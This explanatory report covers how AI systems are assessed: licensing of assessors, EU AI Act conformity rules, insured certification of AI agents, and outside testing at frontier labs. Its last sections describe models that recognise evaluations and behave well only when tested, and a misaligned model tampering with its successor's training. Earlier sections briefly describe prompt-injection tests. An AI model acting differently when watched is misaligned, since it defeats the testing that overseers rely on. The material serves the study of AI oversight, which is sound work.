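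The best argument for licensing is that clients often can't judge an assessor's work, even afterwards. In New York, where the law requires no qualification, one auditor used randomly generated scores to audit a hiring tool. An exam might have kept that auditor out, and a regulator with a register could have removed them from it. But licensing wouldn't have stopped employers from paying for an audit and then hiding the result. A licence also doesn't give an assessor access to data, so a licensed assessor at the two organisations in the Carnegie Mellon trials might still have ended up with no outcome data.

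How well a voluntary credential screens out incompetent assessors depends on who applies for it. Suppose that 60 of 100 assessors are competent, and that an exam passes 90% of the competent ones and 30% of the others. If all 100 take it, 54 competent and 12 incompetent assessors pass, so 82% of certificate holders are competent, up from 60% of the whole group. Clients gain, although six competent assessors fail. But an interviewee in *Going pro?* said that many experienced assessors don't need another certificate. If only 20 of the competent assessors take the exam, along with all 40 of the others, 18 competent and 12 incompetent assessors pass. That makes 60% of certificate holders competent, the same share as among the 70 assessors without one, so a client who chooses a certificate holder is no more likely to get a competent assessor.

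Making the licence compulsory would solve this, but it would also reduce the range of assessors, because large firms can pay for courses and paperwork more easily than small ones. One interviewee feared that the audit requirements in the EU's Digital Services Act had let the biggest accounting and consulting firms take over that market. The roadmap warns that AI lacks diversity and that assessors need varied backgrounds to challenge the assumptions built into a system. Yet none of the consortium's founding members is there specifically to represent patients, tenants, job applicants or any other group that AI systems are used to judge.

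Unlicensed outsiders have also done some of the most useful work. Clinicians and data scientists in Michigan exposed the weakness of the sepsis alarm, and students at Cornell showed how few employers in New York had published an audit. A rule that only licensed assessors may examine AI systems would have excluded both groups. It would make more sense to require a licence only for mandatory audits and leave researchers, journalists and affected people free to investigate.

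Even then, what assessors learned to get a licence would quickly go out of date. Toxicologists on the British register renew their registration every five years, and Groves and colleagues suggest periodic renewal for AI assessors too. Five years is too long for AI. An assessor who qualified in 2021 would have learned to check models that classify and predict, and could still hold a valid licence in 2026 while assessing agents that book appointments and move money. A licence could instead require a grounding in statistics, evidence and professional conduct, which changes slowly, plus short modules on particular kinds of system. The modules would expire after a year or two.

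## Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The British plan leaves companies free to decide whether anyone assesses their AI, but the EU's AI Act requires an assessment of every system it classes as high-risk. The provider, which is the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name, must complete the assessment before the sale. For most high-risk systems, the provider does the assessment itself. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the start of these rules from August 2026 to December 2027 at the earliest because the technical standards and outside assessors were not ready.

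Suppose a company sells a tool that ranks job applicants for employers based on their CVs. Recruitment is one of the uses in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk applications. A listed system is exempt from the high-risk rules if it doesn't materially influence decisions, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. But the exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, as a CV ranking does. An employer in New York can avoid the bias audit by giving a tool's score less weight than the interview, but the CV company can't avoid the EU rules this way.

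### What the provider has to show

*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the law firm Osborne Clarke, reproduces the whole Act with the changes marked. Articles 9 to 15 of the Act cover the AI system, and Article 17 covers the organisation that provides it.

| Subject | What the Act requires | At the CV company |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Find and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and test against thresholds set in advance | Lists the risk of rejecting qualified women too often, and decides what gap is acceptable |
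| Data | Relevant, sufficiently representative data, as free of errors as possible and checked for bias | Discovers that most of the past hires in its data are men under 40 |
| Documentation | A technical file on design, data, tests and limits, plus automatic logs | Keeps signed and dated test reports |
| Instructions | Tell customers how accurate the system is and where it fails | Warns that the tool ranks career changers poorly |
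| Human oversight | People can understand, override and stop the system | Lets recruiters reverse a ranking and switch the tool off |
| Accuracy and robustness | An "appropriate" level of accuracy, and resistance to errors and attacks | Tests unusual layouts and CVs with hidden text meant to fool the tool |
| Quality management | Written procedures for design, testing, data, incidents and responsibility | Names the person who approves each new version |

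The Act covers technical and ethical quality. It leaves the employer to judge whether the tool is worth its price, which this table does not address.

To check for racial bias, the company needs data on applicants' race, and EU data protection law normally restricts the use of such data. The Act makes an exception if using the data is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and no other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would do. The provider must then limit access to the data and delete them once it has corrected the bias. Even with this exception, the company may not be able to get the data, because applicants can still decline to state their race, as many did in New York.

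### How the company assesses itself

Annex VI sets out the procedure for self-assessment, called internal control. A guide by AESIA (2025), Spain's agency for supervising AI, reproduces its steps. The CV company has to check that

1. its quality management system meets Article 17;
2. the technical file shows that the tool meets the requirements for high-risk systems;
3. the way it designed and developed the tool, and its plan for monitoring the tool after sale, match the file.

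No one outside the company takes part in the assessment. The company then signs an EU declaration of conformity, taking responsibility for the result, and keeps it for ten years in case an authority asks to see it. It adds the CE marking, which also appears on toys and lifts, and registers the tool in a public EU database. AESIA describes the marking as an indicator of conformity rather than a test.

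The database entry includes the instructions for use, so a rejected applicant could look up the company's declared accuracy. Authorities can access the technical file, which contains the tests behind that figure, but the public cannot. New York's law is more open in this respect because it requires employers to publish the auditor's results for each group.

After the sale, the company must collect and analyse data on how the tool performs, and report serious incidents, which can include breaches of anti-discrimination law. The European Commission has until September 2027 to publish guidance and a voluntary template for monitoring plans.

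A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, except when a system continues to learn in use and the provider specified the changes in the technical file at the first assessment. The company could state there that the tool will keep learning from recruiters' choices, and describe how its performance may change. Versions that stay within this description need no new assessment. The exception is practical for a product that changes every month, but it conflicts with the view of Nessler and colleagues that a retrained model needs a new test. Monitoring after sale would have to catch a version that had learned the recruiters' prejudices.

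### When an outside assessor is compulsory

Suppose the company also sells a camera system that records attendance by recognising employees as they walk past. Biometric systems like this are the only group in Annex III for which the provider may need a notified body, an outside assessor that a national authority has designated. A scanner that only confirms that a person is who they claim to be is not high-risk under the biometrics heading. The European Commission's *Article 43*, a page in its online guide to the Act, explains when a notified body is required.

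| | CV tool | Camera system |
|---|---|---|
| Provider has fully applied the official standards | Self-assessment | Provider chooses self-assessment or a notified body |
| Standards are missing, or the provider has applied only part of them | Self-assessment | Notified body |
| Who chooses the outside assessor | Not applicable | The provider |

The provider can't choose a notified body when the customer is a law enforcement, immigration or asylum authority or an EU institution. A public market surveillance authority does the assessment instead.

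Under Annex VII, the notified body audits the provider's quality management system and examines the technical file. It has access to the training, validation and test data, and if the provider's tests don't convince it, it can demand more or run its own. If all other reasonable means fail, it can ask for access to the trained model. It then carries out periodic audits. These rights are much stronger than those the New York auditors or the Carnegie Mellon researchers had.

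The much lighter scrutiny of the CV tool is hard to justify. An employee whom the camera fails to recognise will usually find out and complain, but an applicant whom the tool ranks too low may never learn why nobody called. The European Commission can extend the notified-body procedure to the other uses in Annex III, but it must first consider how well self-assessment works and whether the notified bodies have enough capacity. A shortage of assessors is therefore a legal reason to keep self-assessment.

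AI in products such as lifts and medical devices follows a different route. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026), written by researchers at Germany's accreditation body, maps this route across the EU's product laws. A safety component that uses AI goes through the procedure for the product it belongs to, and counts as high-risk only if that product already needs a third-party assessment. This avoids assessing a product twice, but it doesn't account for the possibility that adding AI makes a low-risk product more dangerous. For example, custom-made medical software may need no third-party assessment, and so fall outside the high-risk rules, even if it informs decisions that could cause a patient's death.

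They also found that several product procedures include no audit of quality management, although the Act's own procedures depend on it. The Digital Omnibus, published in the EU's Official Journal a week after their article, addresses this gap: the assessment of an AI system in a product must now also cover the provider's quality management.

### Who can be a notified body

The European Commission's *Article 31*, from the same online guide, lists the conditions:

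- Independence: the body must be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and any other operator with an economic interest in the system. The body itself, its top managers and its assessors may not be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems.
- Consultancy: it may not do anything that could conflict with its independent judgment, and the article singles out consultancy.
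- Competence: it needs permanent access to technical, legal, scientific and administrative staff who know the relevant types of AI and data. If it subcontracts work, it needs enough expertise of its own to evaluate the result.
- Confidentiality: staff must keep what they learn secret, except from the national authority that oversees them or where a law requires disclosure.
- Insurance: it must have liability insurance, unless the state accepts liability or carries out the assessment itself.

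BSI worries about firms that both build and assess AI, and the ban on involvement in development would exclude them. The competence rule is also more specific than Singapore's accreditation or New York's law, since a body applies for particular codes that describe the use and the technology. To assess the camera system, a body would need the codes for remote biometric identification and for systems that process images and video. AI agents fall under a code for emerging technologies.

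A body can show its competence through accreditation. For this, Europe's association of accreditation bodies recommends the standard for product certifiers rather than the one for management-system certifiers, because Annex VII covers the AI system's technical documentation as well as the organisation.

The provider can choose any designated body and hires it under contract, so a commercial tie remains despite Article 31. Jacobs and colleagues note that legal scholars have criticised the Act for this. The body's duty of confidentiality also makes it hard for outsiders to detect leniency.

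A reliable count of the bodies designated so far is hard to find. In March 2026 the German testing company DEKRA (2026) announced that it was the first to be accredited for biometric systems under the Act. Accreditation supports a body's application for designation, but the body can't carry out these assessments until a national authority designates it. When the European Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, it listed delays in designating assessors among the problems that could jeopardise the Act. As a stopgap, notified bodies that already assess products such as medical devices may also assess the AI in them, if an authority has checked their independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028. This arrangement doesn't help providers of biometric systems that aren't part of such products.

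### Harmonised standards

A provider cannot tell exactly what the Act requires from phrases such as "sufficiently representative" and "appropriate level of accuracy". Harmonised standards are supposed to turn these phrases into technical specifications. The Commission requests the standards, and the European standards organisations write them, in this case through a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the Official Journal, authorities presume that a system conforming to it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This is called the presumption of conformity. The provider may use another method, but then has to show that it is good enough.

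| Standard | Latest reported position |
|---|---|
| EN 18286, quality management | Adopted on 12 July 2026; cited in the Official Journal on 14 October |
| Risk management, data quality and human oversight | In development |
| ISO/IEC 25059, second edition (the AI quality model) | Enquiry closed in March 2026; publication planned for July 2027 |

The dates for EN 18286 come from Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation, and the second row comes from the European Commission's *General FAQ*. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls EN 18286 the first standard to support the AI Act, so the 2023 edition of the quality model, which CEN adopted in 2024, was not a supporting standard. An assessor can still use that model to organise an evaluation, but conforming to it creates no presumption of conformity with the Act.

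The new standard helps the CV company set up its procedures, but it doesn't allow the provider of the camera system to assess its own system. The standard covers the organisation, and self-assessment depends on standards for the system's own requirements, such as data and accuracy. If those standards are still missing in December 2027, a notified body will have to assess the camera system.

To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided to skip the formal vote on a standard if national members approve it at the earlier enquiry stage, when they vote and comment. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), comments from the enquiry are then held over for the next version. A provider could therefore gain the presumption of conformity by following a standard with faults that national members had already pointed out.

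### The new dates and the systems they miss

The requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, including recruitment and biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

Systems already on the market before those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, and a single sale is enough to qualify. If the CV company sells its tool to one employer in November 2027, it can keep selling the same model to others afterwards without a conformity assessment. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. The exemption spares companies from redoing old products, but it also gives them a reason to leave a flawed design alone, since a major repair could bring the tool under the full rules.

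### From a legal phrase to a criterion

Until the standards are complete, an assessor needs another way to make the Act's wording testable. Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues (2023), in *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, offer one. Their catalogue, from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, covers fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. The Act requires the CV company to look for biases likely to lead to discrimination. With the catalogue's steps for fairness, an assessor could proceed like this:

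1. Protection requirements: decide how much harm unfairness could do. Here it could cost people jobs, so the need for protection is high.
2. Risk analysis and objectives: describe how the harm could arise. The tool may have learned from past hires to mark down career breaks, which are more common among women. The objective is that suitable women and men have the same chance of an interview.
3. Criteria: make the objective measurable. Among applicants whom a panel of recruiters considers suitable, the tool's rejection rate for women may exceed the rate for men by at most 5 percentage points.
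4. Measures: record what the company did about the data, the model, the software around it and its operation. It might have rebalanced the training data and arranged for recruiters to review a sample of rejected CVs every month.
5. Overall assessment: judge whether the evidence meets the criterion and whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

The criterion in step 3 does not specify whether the 5-point limit applies to the measured gap alone or also to its margin of error. Suppose the panel finds 400 suitable women and 400 suitable men, and the tool rejects 48 of the women (12%) and 40 of the men (10%). The measured gap is 2 points with a margin of error of about 4.3, so the true gap could be as large as 6.3 points. The tool passes if only the measured gap must stay below 5 points, but fails if the whole margin must. With 1,600 applicants in each group and the same rejection rates, the margin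 shrinks to about 2.2 points and the tool passes either way. An assessor should therefore settle the sample size and the treatment of uncertainty together with the threshold, before seeing the results.

The figure of 5 points is invented. Poretschkin and colleagues stress that criteria depend on context, and that a tool for analysing job applications needs different criteria from a system that inspects car bodies. As with the ISO quality model, someone still has to choose the number and justify it.

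capAI, a procedure that Luciano Floridi and colleagues at Oxford published in 2022, puts more weight on the organisation. It takes a company through an internal review of each stage of a system's life, from design to retirement. The company also fills in a short datasheet for the EU database and can publish a scorecard for customers. Floridi and colleagues wrote capAI for an earlier draft of the Act, so a company that uses it now has to check each step against the final text.

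### The objection that paperwork replaces testing

Nessler and colleagues objected that the 2023 draft of the Act would produce a huge volume of documents without setting any testable level of quality. In their view, a certificate based on an assessment under that draft would create a false sense of trust. They called the term "sufficiently representative" meaningless for test data unless somebody draws the data at random, after training, from a precisely defined population.

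They want every conformity assessment to include such a random test, against minimum performance requirements derived from the risks. In conventional engineering, a risk analysis estimates how likely a failure is. They argue that for a trained model it should instead set the highest acceptable failure rate, and the test should then confirm that the model stays within it. One of the three, Thomas Doms, worked for TÜV Austria, a certification company that could gain from compulsory testing, but the statistical argument doesn't depend on his employer's interests.

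The final Act only partly answers the objection. Providers must test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance, but they choose both themselves, and the Act doesn't require random samples. A company could set a lenient threshold, test on a convenient set of old CVs, document everything properly and sign the declaration.

According to Nessler and colleagues, the people drafting the European standards held that real guarantees of how an AI system performs would be unrealistic and too complex. Nessler and colleagues disagree with the drafters, so their summary may be unfair. They concede that the tests need many independent cases, but call the effort inevitable for many applications. They accept some artificial test cases, or extra sampling of critical situations, if the assessor can justify this mathematically.

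The drafters' position is weak for the camera system. Whether the camera has identified the right person is a matter of fact, and about 3,000 random cases without a false match would show with 95% confidence that the false-match rate is below one in 1,000. The drafters' position is stronger for the CV tool, because nobody learns how the rejected applicants would have done in the job and recruiters disagree about who is suitable. Even so, a random sample of real applications would show how often the tool and a panel of recruiters differ, and for which groups. A notified body can insist on further tests of the camera system before it issues a certificate, whereas the company selling the CV tool decides before the sale whether its own test was good enough.

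## Insured certification of AI agents

Under the EU rules, most providers of high-risk systems judge their own tests. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, sells a private alternative for AI agents. It tests an agent, certifies it and arranges insurance against the losses the agent may still cause. Whoever pays the claims loses money if the tests are too lenient, so they have a reason to want honest tests. Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, including a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic.

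### Fifty-one requirements

AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, dates from 2025 and changes every quarter. The July 2026 version has 51 requirements in six areas. AIUC reproduces it in *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system.

| Area | Requirements | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data away from another; stop leaks of passwords |
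| Security | 10 | Detect attacks; stop the agent from exceeding its permissions |
| Safety | 12 | Prevent harmful answers and answers outside the agent's purpose |
| Reliability | 4 | Prevent hallucinations and unsafe use of other software |
| Accountability | 15 | Keep logs; plan for failures; tell people they are dealing with an AI |
| Society | 2 | Prevent misuse for cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction |

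Each requirement comes with controls, the specific steps a vendor takes to meet it. According to Limebear's *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, there are 130 controls, 65 mandatory and 65 optional, depending on what the agent does. Some controls require only a document as evidence. For the policy on customers' input data, myctrl.tools' *Establish input data policy* lists the vendor's terms of service, privacy policy or data processing agreement as typical evidence.

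Six other requirements call for outside testing at least every three months, covering adversarial attacks, harmful outputs, out-of-scope outputs, other risks specific to the agent, hallucinations and tool calls. A tool call is an instruction the agent sends to other software, such as a payment system.

AIUC's submission gives the example of an agent that might issue a refund without permission. The vendor limits the agent to approved tools, caps the number or value of its transactions, and logs every call. A tester then tries to make it take unauthorised actions or reach restricted data. The report records the findings, any repairs and the result of a retest. Human approval of sensitive actions is optional.

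Two AIUC-1 requirements on human control are also optional: flagging high-risk outputs for human review, and letting users pause, stop or redirect the agent. An agent could be certified without either feature, although the vendor's failure plans should include a way to freeze the system. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems.

The two requirements about society are the weakest part of the standard. Both rely mainly on test results from the developer of the underlying model, so the certificate adds no outside test of these risks. The standard covers bias under safety rather than society. It requires outside testers to look for biased outputs, but vendors can choose whether to monitor for discriminatory patterns themselves.

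### Four stages and a retest every quarter

Certification usually takes four to eight weeks. Limebear describes four stages:

1. A gap assessment compares the agent's existing policies and safeguards with the standard.
2. The vendor fixes the gaps.
3. AIUC attacks the production system, looking for hallucinations, data leaks, unsafe tool calls and other failures.
4. An outside auditor examines the evidence.

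AIUC says in its submission that it issues the certificate after reviewing the assessment materials. Sensiba, one of the audit firms, confirms that its report goes to AIUC for that purpose. Limebear, however, writes that the auditor decides whether to issue the certificate.

The certificate lasts 12 months. AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter, and the auditor reviews all the controls again after a year. Repeated testing suits agents better than a single test because a vendor may replace the model or connect new tools at any time. But the published requirements set no maximum failure rate. In its guide *AIUC-1 Explained*, Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, also found no public rule on what happens when an agent fails a retest. Buyers should therefore ask for the latest quarterly results even if the certificate is valid.

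### ElevenLabs' 5,835 tests

ElevenLabs, where Limebear works, makes AI voices and a platform on which other companies build voice agents for customer support, sales and scheduling. On 11 February 2026, it announced the first insurance policy based on AIUC-1 (ElevenLabs, 2026). The company's agents had undergone 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories.

AIUC modelled the test scenarios on documented failures of real systems, ranging from hallucinations to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads or hears. The certification also addresses data leaks, unauthorised actions and security weaknesses. ElevenLabs doesn't list the 14 categories, but it says companies can now insure against, for example, an agent telling a customer something incorrect. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an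 interview with AIUC's chief executive, says the policy covers data leakage and financial loss from hallucinations. Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance* says the policy can also cover agents that ElevenLabs' customers deploy.

| Detail | What ElevenLabs announced |
|---|---|
| Number of tests | 5,835 |
| Failures, overall or by category | Nothing |
| Price | Nothing |
| Most the policy will pay | Nothing |
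| Exclusions | Nothing |
| Insurer | "Leading insurers" |

The only public figure for the coverage limit is a general one. Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million* reports that AIUC claimed at its 2025 launch that its policies covered losses of up to $50 million. Limebear says the process produces pass and fail rates for each risk category. Vendors receive these rates in a full report, which they can show to buyers, but the public sees only that the tests confirmed the agents' "robustness".

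Even if the agents passed all 5,835 tests, the result would be weaker evidence than the total makes it seem. An even split would put about 417 tests in each category. If the agents passed all 417, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate in that category would be 0.7%. That bound assumes the tests are independent, but Mindgard points out that such totals count many variants of the same attack. Like the attacks on Changi Airport's assistant, the tests also provide little evidence about how the agents handle ordinary calls.

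The tests also can't have covered every agent on the platform, which runs more than three million. Each customer adds its own instructions, data and tools. AIUC itself told the Financial Stability Board that a provider's certificate doesn't show that a particular use is properly configured and controlled. Customers can have their own agents certified, and ElevenLabs says these customers start with up to 75% of the requirements met. Immobiliare.it, an Italian property site, took four weeks to get an agent that answers enquiries about homes certified, and setting up the tests took less than two hours of engineering time.

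ElevenLabs also helps AIUC write the requirements for voice agents. It knows the subject, but it has to meet those requirements itself.

### From a failure rate to a premium

An insurer needs to know how much an agent's failures will cost in an average year:

expected cost = N × f × c × L

Here N is the number of conversations a year, f is the share in which the agent fails, c is the share of failures that lead to a paid claim, and L is the average payment.

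Suppose the invented bank uses a voice agent for 200,000 calls a year. In 400 realistic test calls, the agent gives two wrong answers, so f is 0.5%. The insurer guesses that one wrong answer in 50 leads to a claim, and that the average claim costs £1,500. All these numbers are made up.

200,000 × 0.005 × 0.02 × £1,500 = £30,000

If the insurer expects to spend 60% of its premiums on claims and the rest on expenses, commission and profit, it charges £50,000.

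The estimate is imprecise because it is based on only two failures in 400 calls. The 95% range for the true failure rate is about 0.06% to 1.8%, so the expected cost could be anywhere from £3,600 to £108,000. More test calls would narrow this range but would not improve the estimates of c or L, because a test can't show how often a misinformed customer will complain or what a court will award.

Insurers normally rely on past claims for those numbers. If claims arise independently, the margin of error on the estimated number per year is roughly 2/√k, where k is the number of claims observed. A motor insurer with 10,000 claims can estimate it to within about 2%. With 25 claims, the margin is 40%, and with four it is as large as the estimate. Insurance for AI agents is new, and the first policy based on AIUC-1 is less than a year old. Past claims also quickly become less useful when vendors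 keep changing the models and giving agents new powers. A guess about one number can decide the result, as with the 10 minutes saved per answer in Stanford's projection for ChatEHR.

### Many agents failing at once

Insurers can usually cover large losses because most of their customers don't have them in the same year. Suppose an insurer covers 100 companies, each with a 1% chance of a £1 million loss in a given year. It expects to pay £1 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will pay £5 million or more only about once in 300 years.

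Now suppose all 100 companies use the same model, and the only danger is a faulty update that breaks every agent at once. If this has a 1% chance of happening each year, the expected annual cost is still £1 million, but in a year when it happens the insurer owes £100 million. Testing each agent separately would give the same failure rates in both cases, so the insurer also has to find out what the agents have in common.

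AIUC's submission recognises this danger and recommends that banks and their supervisors track how many institutions depend on the same model, platform or data source. It also warns that relying on a few assessors or testing methods can produce "correlated false confidence". AIUC's own method would have this effect if it became dominant, because a blind spot in its tests would affect every certificate.

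The large insurers AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American have asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for claims arising from AI systems such as chatbots, according to S&P Global, which cites the *Financial Times*. Losses can be large. Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books.

A company may also not know whether its existing insurance covers an agent. Chubb, another insurer, notes in a guide to AI risk that policy wordings vary widely. The same incident might lead to claims under cyber, crime, professional liability and several other policies. *Chatbots Can Go Awry. Is There an Insurance Hedge for That?* (Weldon, 2025) describes concern about liability that conventional cyber policies don't cover. A policy written for AI agents can settle in advance whether an agent is covered, which is useful to a buyer even if the certificate behind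 the policy is imperfect.

### Adding a SOC 2 examination

On 19 October 2026, AIUC and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) announced a joint offering. It combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, an established examination for technology suppliers, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). In *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, Bramwell (2026) reports that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents.

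In a SOC 2 examination, a licensed independent accountant assesses an organisation's controls over its information systems. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) describes the AICPA criteria that accountants use. The examination always covers security, and it can also cover availability, confidentiality, privacy, and whether systems process data completely and accurately. A Type I report describes the controls on a single date, and a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. For example, the accountant might take a sample of employees who left and check whether the organisation closed their accounts on time.

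None of this involves talking to the agent. Under the usual rules of the two schemes, the work on a voice agent for the invented bank would divide like this:

| Work | Who does it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 examination | Licensed accountant | Can former employees of the vendor still reach customer data? |
| AIUC-1 controls audit | Auditor accredited by AIUC | Did the responsible manager approve the last change of model? |
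| AIUC-1 technical tests | AIUC | Can a caller trick the agent into revealing someone else's balance? |
| AIUC-1 certificate | AIUC | Does the evidence as a whole meet the standard? |

The two parts complement each other, since an agent can be easy to trick even if the vendor's account controls are excellent, and an agent that resists every attack doesn't stop a former employee from copying the customer database. But SOC 2 examines the vendor's controls, so adding it doesn't provide an outside check on AIUC's tests. The SOC 2 part may also change soon, because the AICPA has proposed new criteria and is taking comments until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*).

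### Who accredits the auditors

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the cybersecurity specialist Lenny Zeltser raises three structural concerns about the scheme's independence. The vendor decides which agent to certify and chooses its own auditor. The third concern, which Zeltser considers the most important, is that AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. Zeltser also notes that AIUC itself accredits the auditors, so no outside body vouches for them.

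Zeltser is right on this point, although audit firms' websites can give the impression that an outside body accredits them for this work. Sensiba, for example, mentions its accreditation by ANAB, an American accreditation body, but that accreditation is for ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI in an organisation. Its accreditation for AIUC-1 is separate, and Limebear confirms that AIUC grants it. BSI, which also audits operational controls for AIUC-1, is a well-established certifier, but its reputation doesn't make AIUC's accreditation independent. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, added AIUC-1 to its public registry, which makes certificates easier to find but is not a form of accreditation.

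Because vendors choose their auditors, an auditor may go easy on a client to win repeat business. Zeltser notes that promises of "fast and easy" audits have already threatened the credibility of SOC reports. AIUC controls the technical tests, so a vendor can't shop around for easier ones, but it can still look for an auditor who is less strict about documents.

Zeltser objects that AIUC-1 doesn't define an AI agent. In July 2026, AIUC proposed a definition for the Financial Stability Board's glossary, but not as a requirement of AIUC-1. It roughly describes an agent as a system that pursues a goal set by someone else and chooses its own actions with some autonomy. Schellman, the first accredited auditor, says that a company with several agents typically starts with the riskiest, which is good practice if vendors follow it. A buyer can't use a certificate for an agent that answers questions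 about opening hours to assess one that moves money. Zeltser advises buyers to check which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered.

AIUC has a further conflict of interest because it helps vendors prepare for the test, then tests them and issues the certificate. According to Schellman, AIUC's team carries out the gap assessment and then works with the vendor on the gaps. The ISO/IEC ban on consultancy is meant to prevent this kind of overlap in roles among certifiers of management systems.

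### Who pays when a certified agent fails

Zeltser compares the scheme to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and many ratings were too high. AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them the opposite incentive, because losses on certified agents would hurt AIUC. Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, a podcast with one of the founders and an auditor from Schellman, argues that insurance through Lloyd's of London gives the tester "skin in the game".

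The argument for insured certification is serious because an insurer that covers a badly tested agent has to pay the resulting claims. The insurer can also charge a lower premium for a safer agent. By contrast, a New York auditor who passes a biased hiring tool collects the same fee whether or not anyone sues.

But the argument applies fully only to the company that pays the claims, and that is apparently not AIUC. Mindgard, citing media reports, says that AIUC is not a licensed insurer. It designs the insurance, sets prices and arranges cover on behalf of a partner, which issues the policy and pays the claims. Mindgard names Beazley as one partner. AIUC earns a commission, part of which may depend on how low the claims are. Since ElevenLabs hasn't named its insurer, outsiders can't tell which company carries the risk on its policy, or how much a claim would cost AIUC.

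An example shows why the difference matters. Suppose an agency keeps 20% of each £50,000 premium and receives a £25,000 bonus from the insurer in any year without a large claim. A vendor applies for cover for a weak agent that has a 10% chance of causing a £1 million claim.

| | Insurer | Agency |
|---|---|---|
| Income from the policy | £40,000 | £10,000 |
| Average loss from the possible claim | £100,000 | £2,500 |
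| Average result | −£60,000 | +£7,500 |

The agency gains by accepting the vendor, even without counting certification fees, while the insurer loses. The insurer therefore has good reason to inspect the agency's tests, cut the agency's commission or end the partnership. Losing its insurer would cost the agency far more than £7,500. The incentive can therefore work, but it depends on how the insurer supervises AIUC, which neither company has published.

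Even a vigilant insurer cares only about harm that leads to a claim. If a voice agent understands some accents badly and those callers give up, the insurer pays nothing. The insurer also doesn't pay for losses above the policy limit, which matters most for the catastrophic misuse that AIUC-1 leaves to the model developers' own tests. And an insurer that distrusts an agent can raise the price or exclude the risk instead of demanding a safer agent.

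If vendors published the terms of their policies, buyers could use them to judge how likely the insurer thinks a loss is. An insurer that charged £50,000 a year for £10 million of cover would expect to lose money unless it believed the chance of a total loss in a year was below one in 200. A much higher price for the same cover would be a warning, even if the agent were certified. ElevenLabs has published neither the price nor the limit.

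## Outside assessors at frontier AI companies

AIUC's standard for agents relies mainly on the developers of the underlying models to test for the worst kinds of misuse. Those developers are a handful of companies that build frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. Outsiders used to test frontier models mostly after they were finished, shortly before release. In autumn 2026, two of the companies gave assessors access earlier, though no law required them to. Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates frontier models, roughly the access its own employees have. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, signed narrower agreements with METR and three other organisations.

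### The case for testing from inside

Apollo Research, which studies whether models work covertly against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing the final checkpoint, the saved copy of the model that the company is about to release, comes too late for some risks. Companies use new models internally long before they release them, and a misaligned model could do damage during that time, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. Apollo cites the Hugging Face incident, a breach at a platform for sharing AI models, which arose much earlier in development than any pre-release test. Testing the model alone also doesn't show whether the company's monitors cover every place where the model runs, or how staff respond to an alarm.

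Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it published this, so it stood to gain from the conclusion, but the argument itself is sound.

Another of Apollo's reasons is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is in a test.

### When the model recognises the test

Suppose a model misbehaves in a share q of the situations it takes for real. It recognises a share a of the tests as tests, and always behaves well in those. The failure rate that testers measure is then

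m = (1 − a) × q

The testers want q but observe m. Dividing by (1 − a) would recover q, but nobody knows a. The same problem affects a clean run. If the model recognises some of the tests, the usual 95% bound of 0.1% after 3,000 clean cases applies only to m, and the bound on q is larger:

| Share of tests recognised | Measured rate if the true rate is 1% | Bound on the true rate after 3,000 clean tests |
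|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 10% |
| 100% | 0% | None |

In the last row, running more tests does not help. Comparisons between versions also become unreliable. If a new model recognises 80% of tests and its predecessor recognised 50%, the measured rate of misbehaviour falls from 0.5% to 0.2% even though both models misbehave equally often in real use.

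In its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, a report on its own testing of the model, OpenAI said the model showed more signs of recognizing that it was being evaluated (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, November 2026). OpenAI also reported that the model took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. This could be because the model behaves better or because it is better at spotting a simulation, and the test scores alone can't show which.

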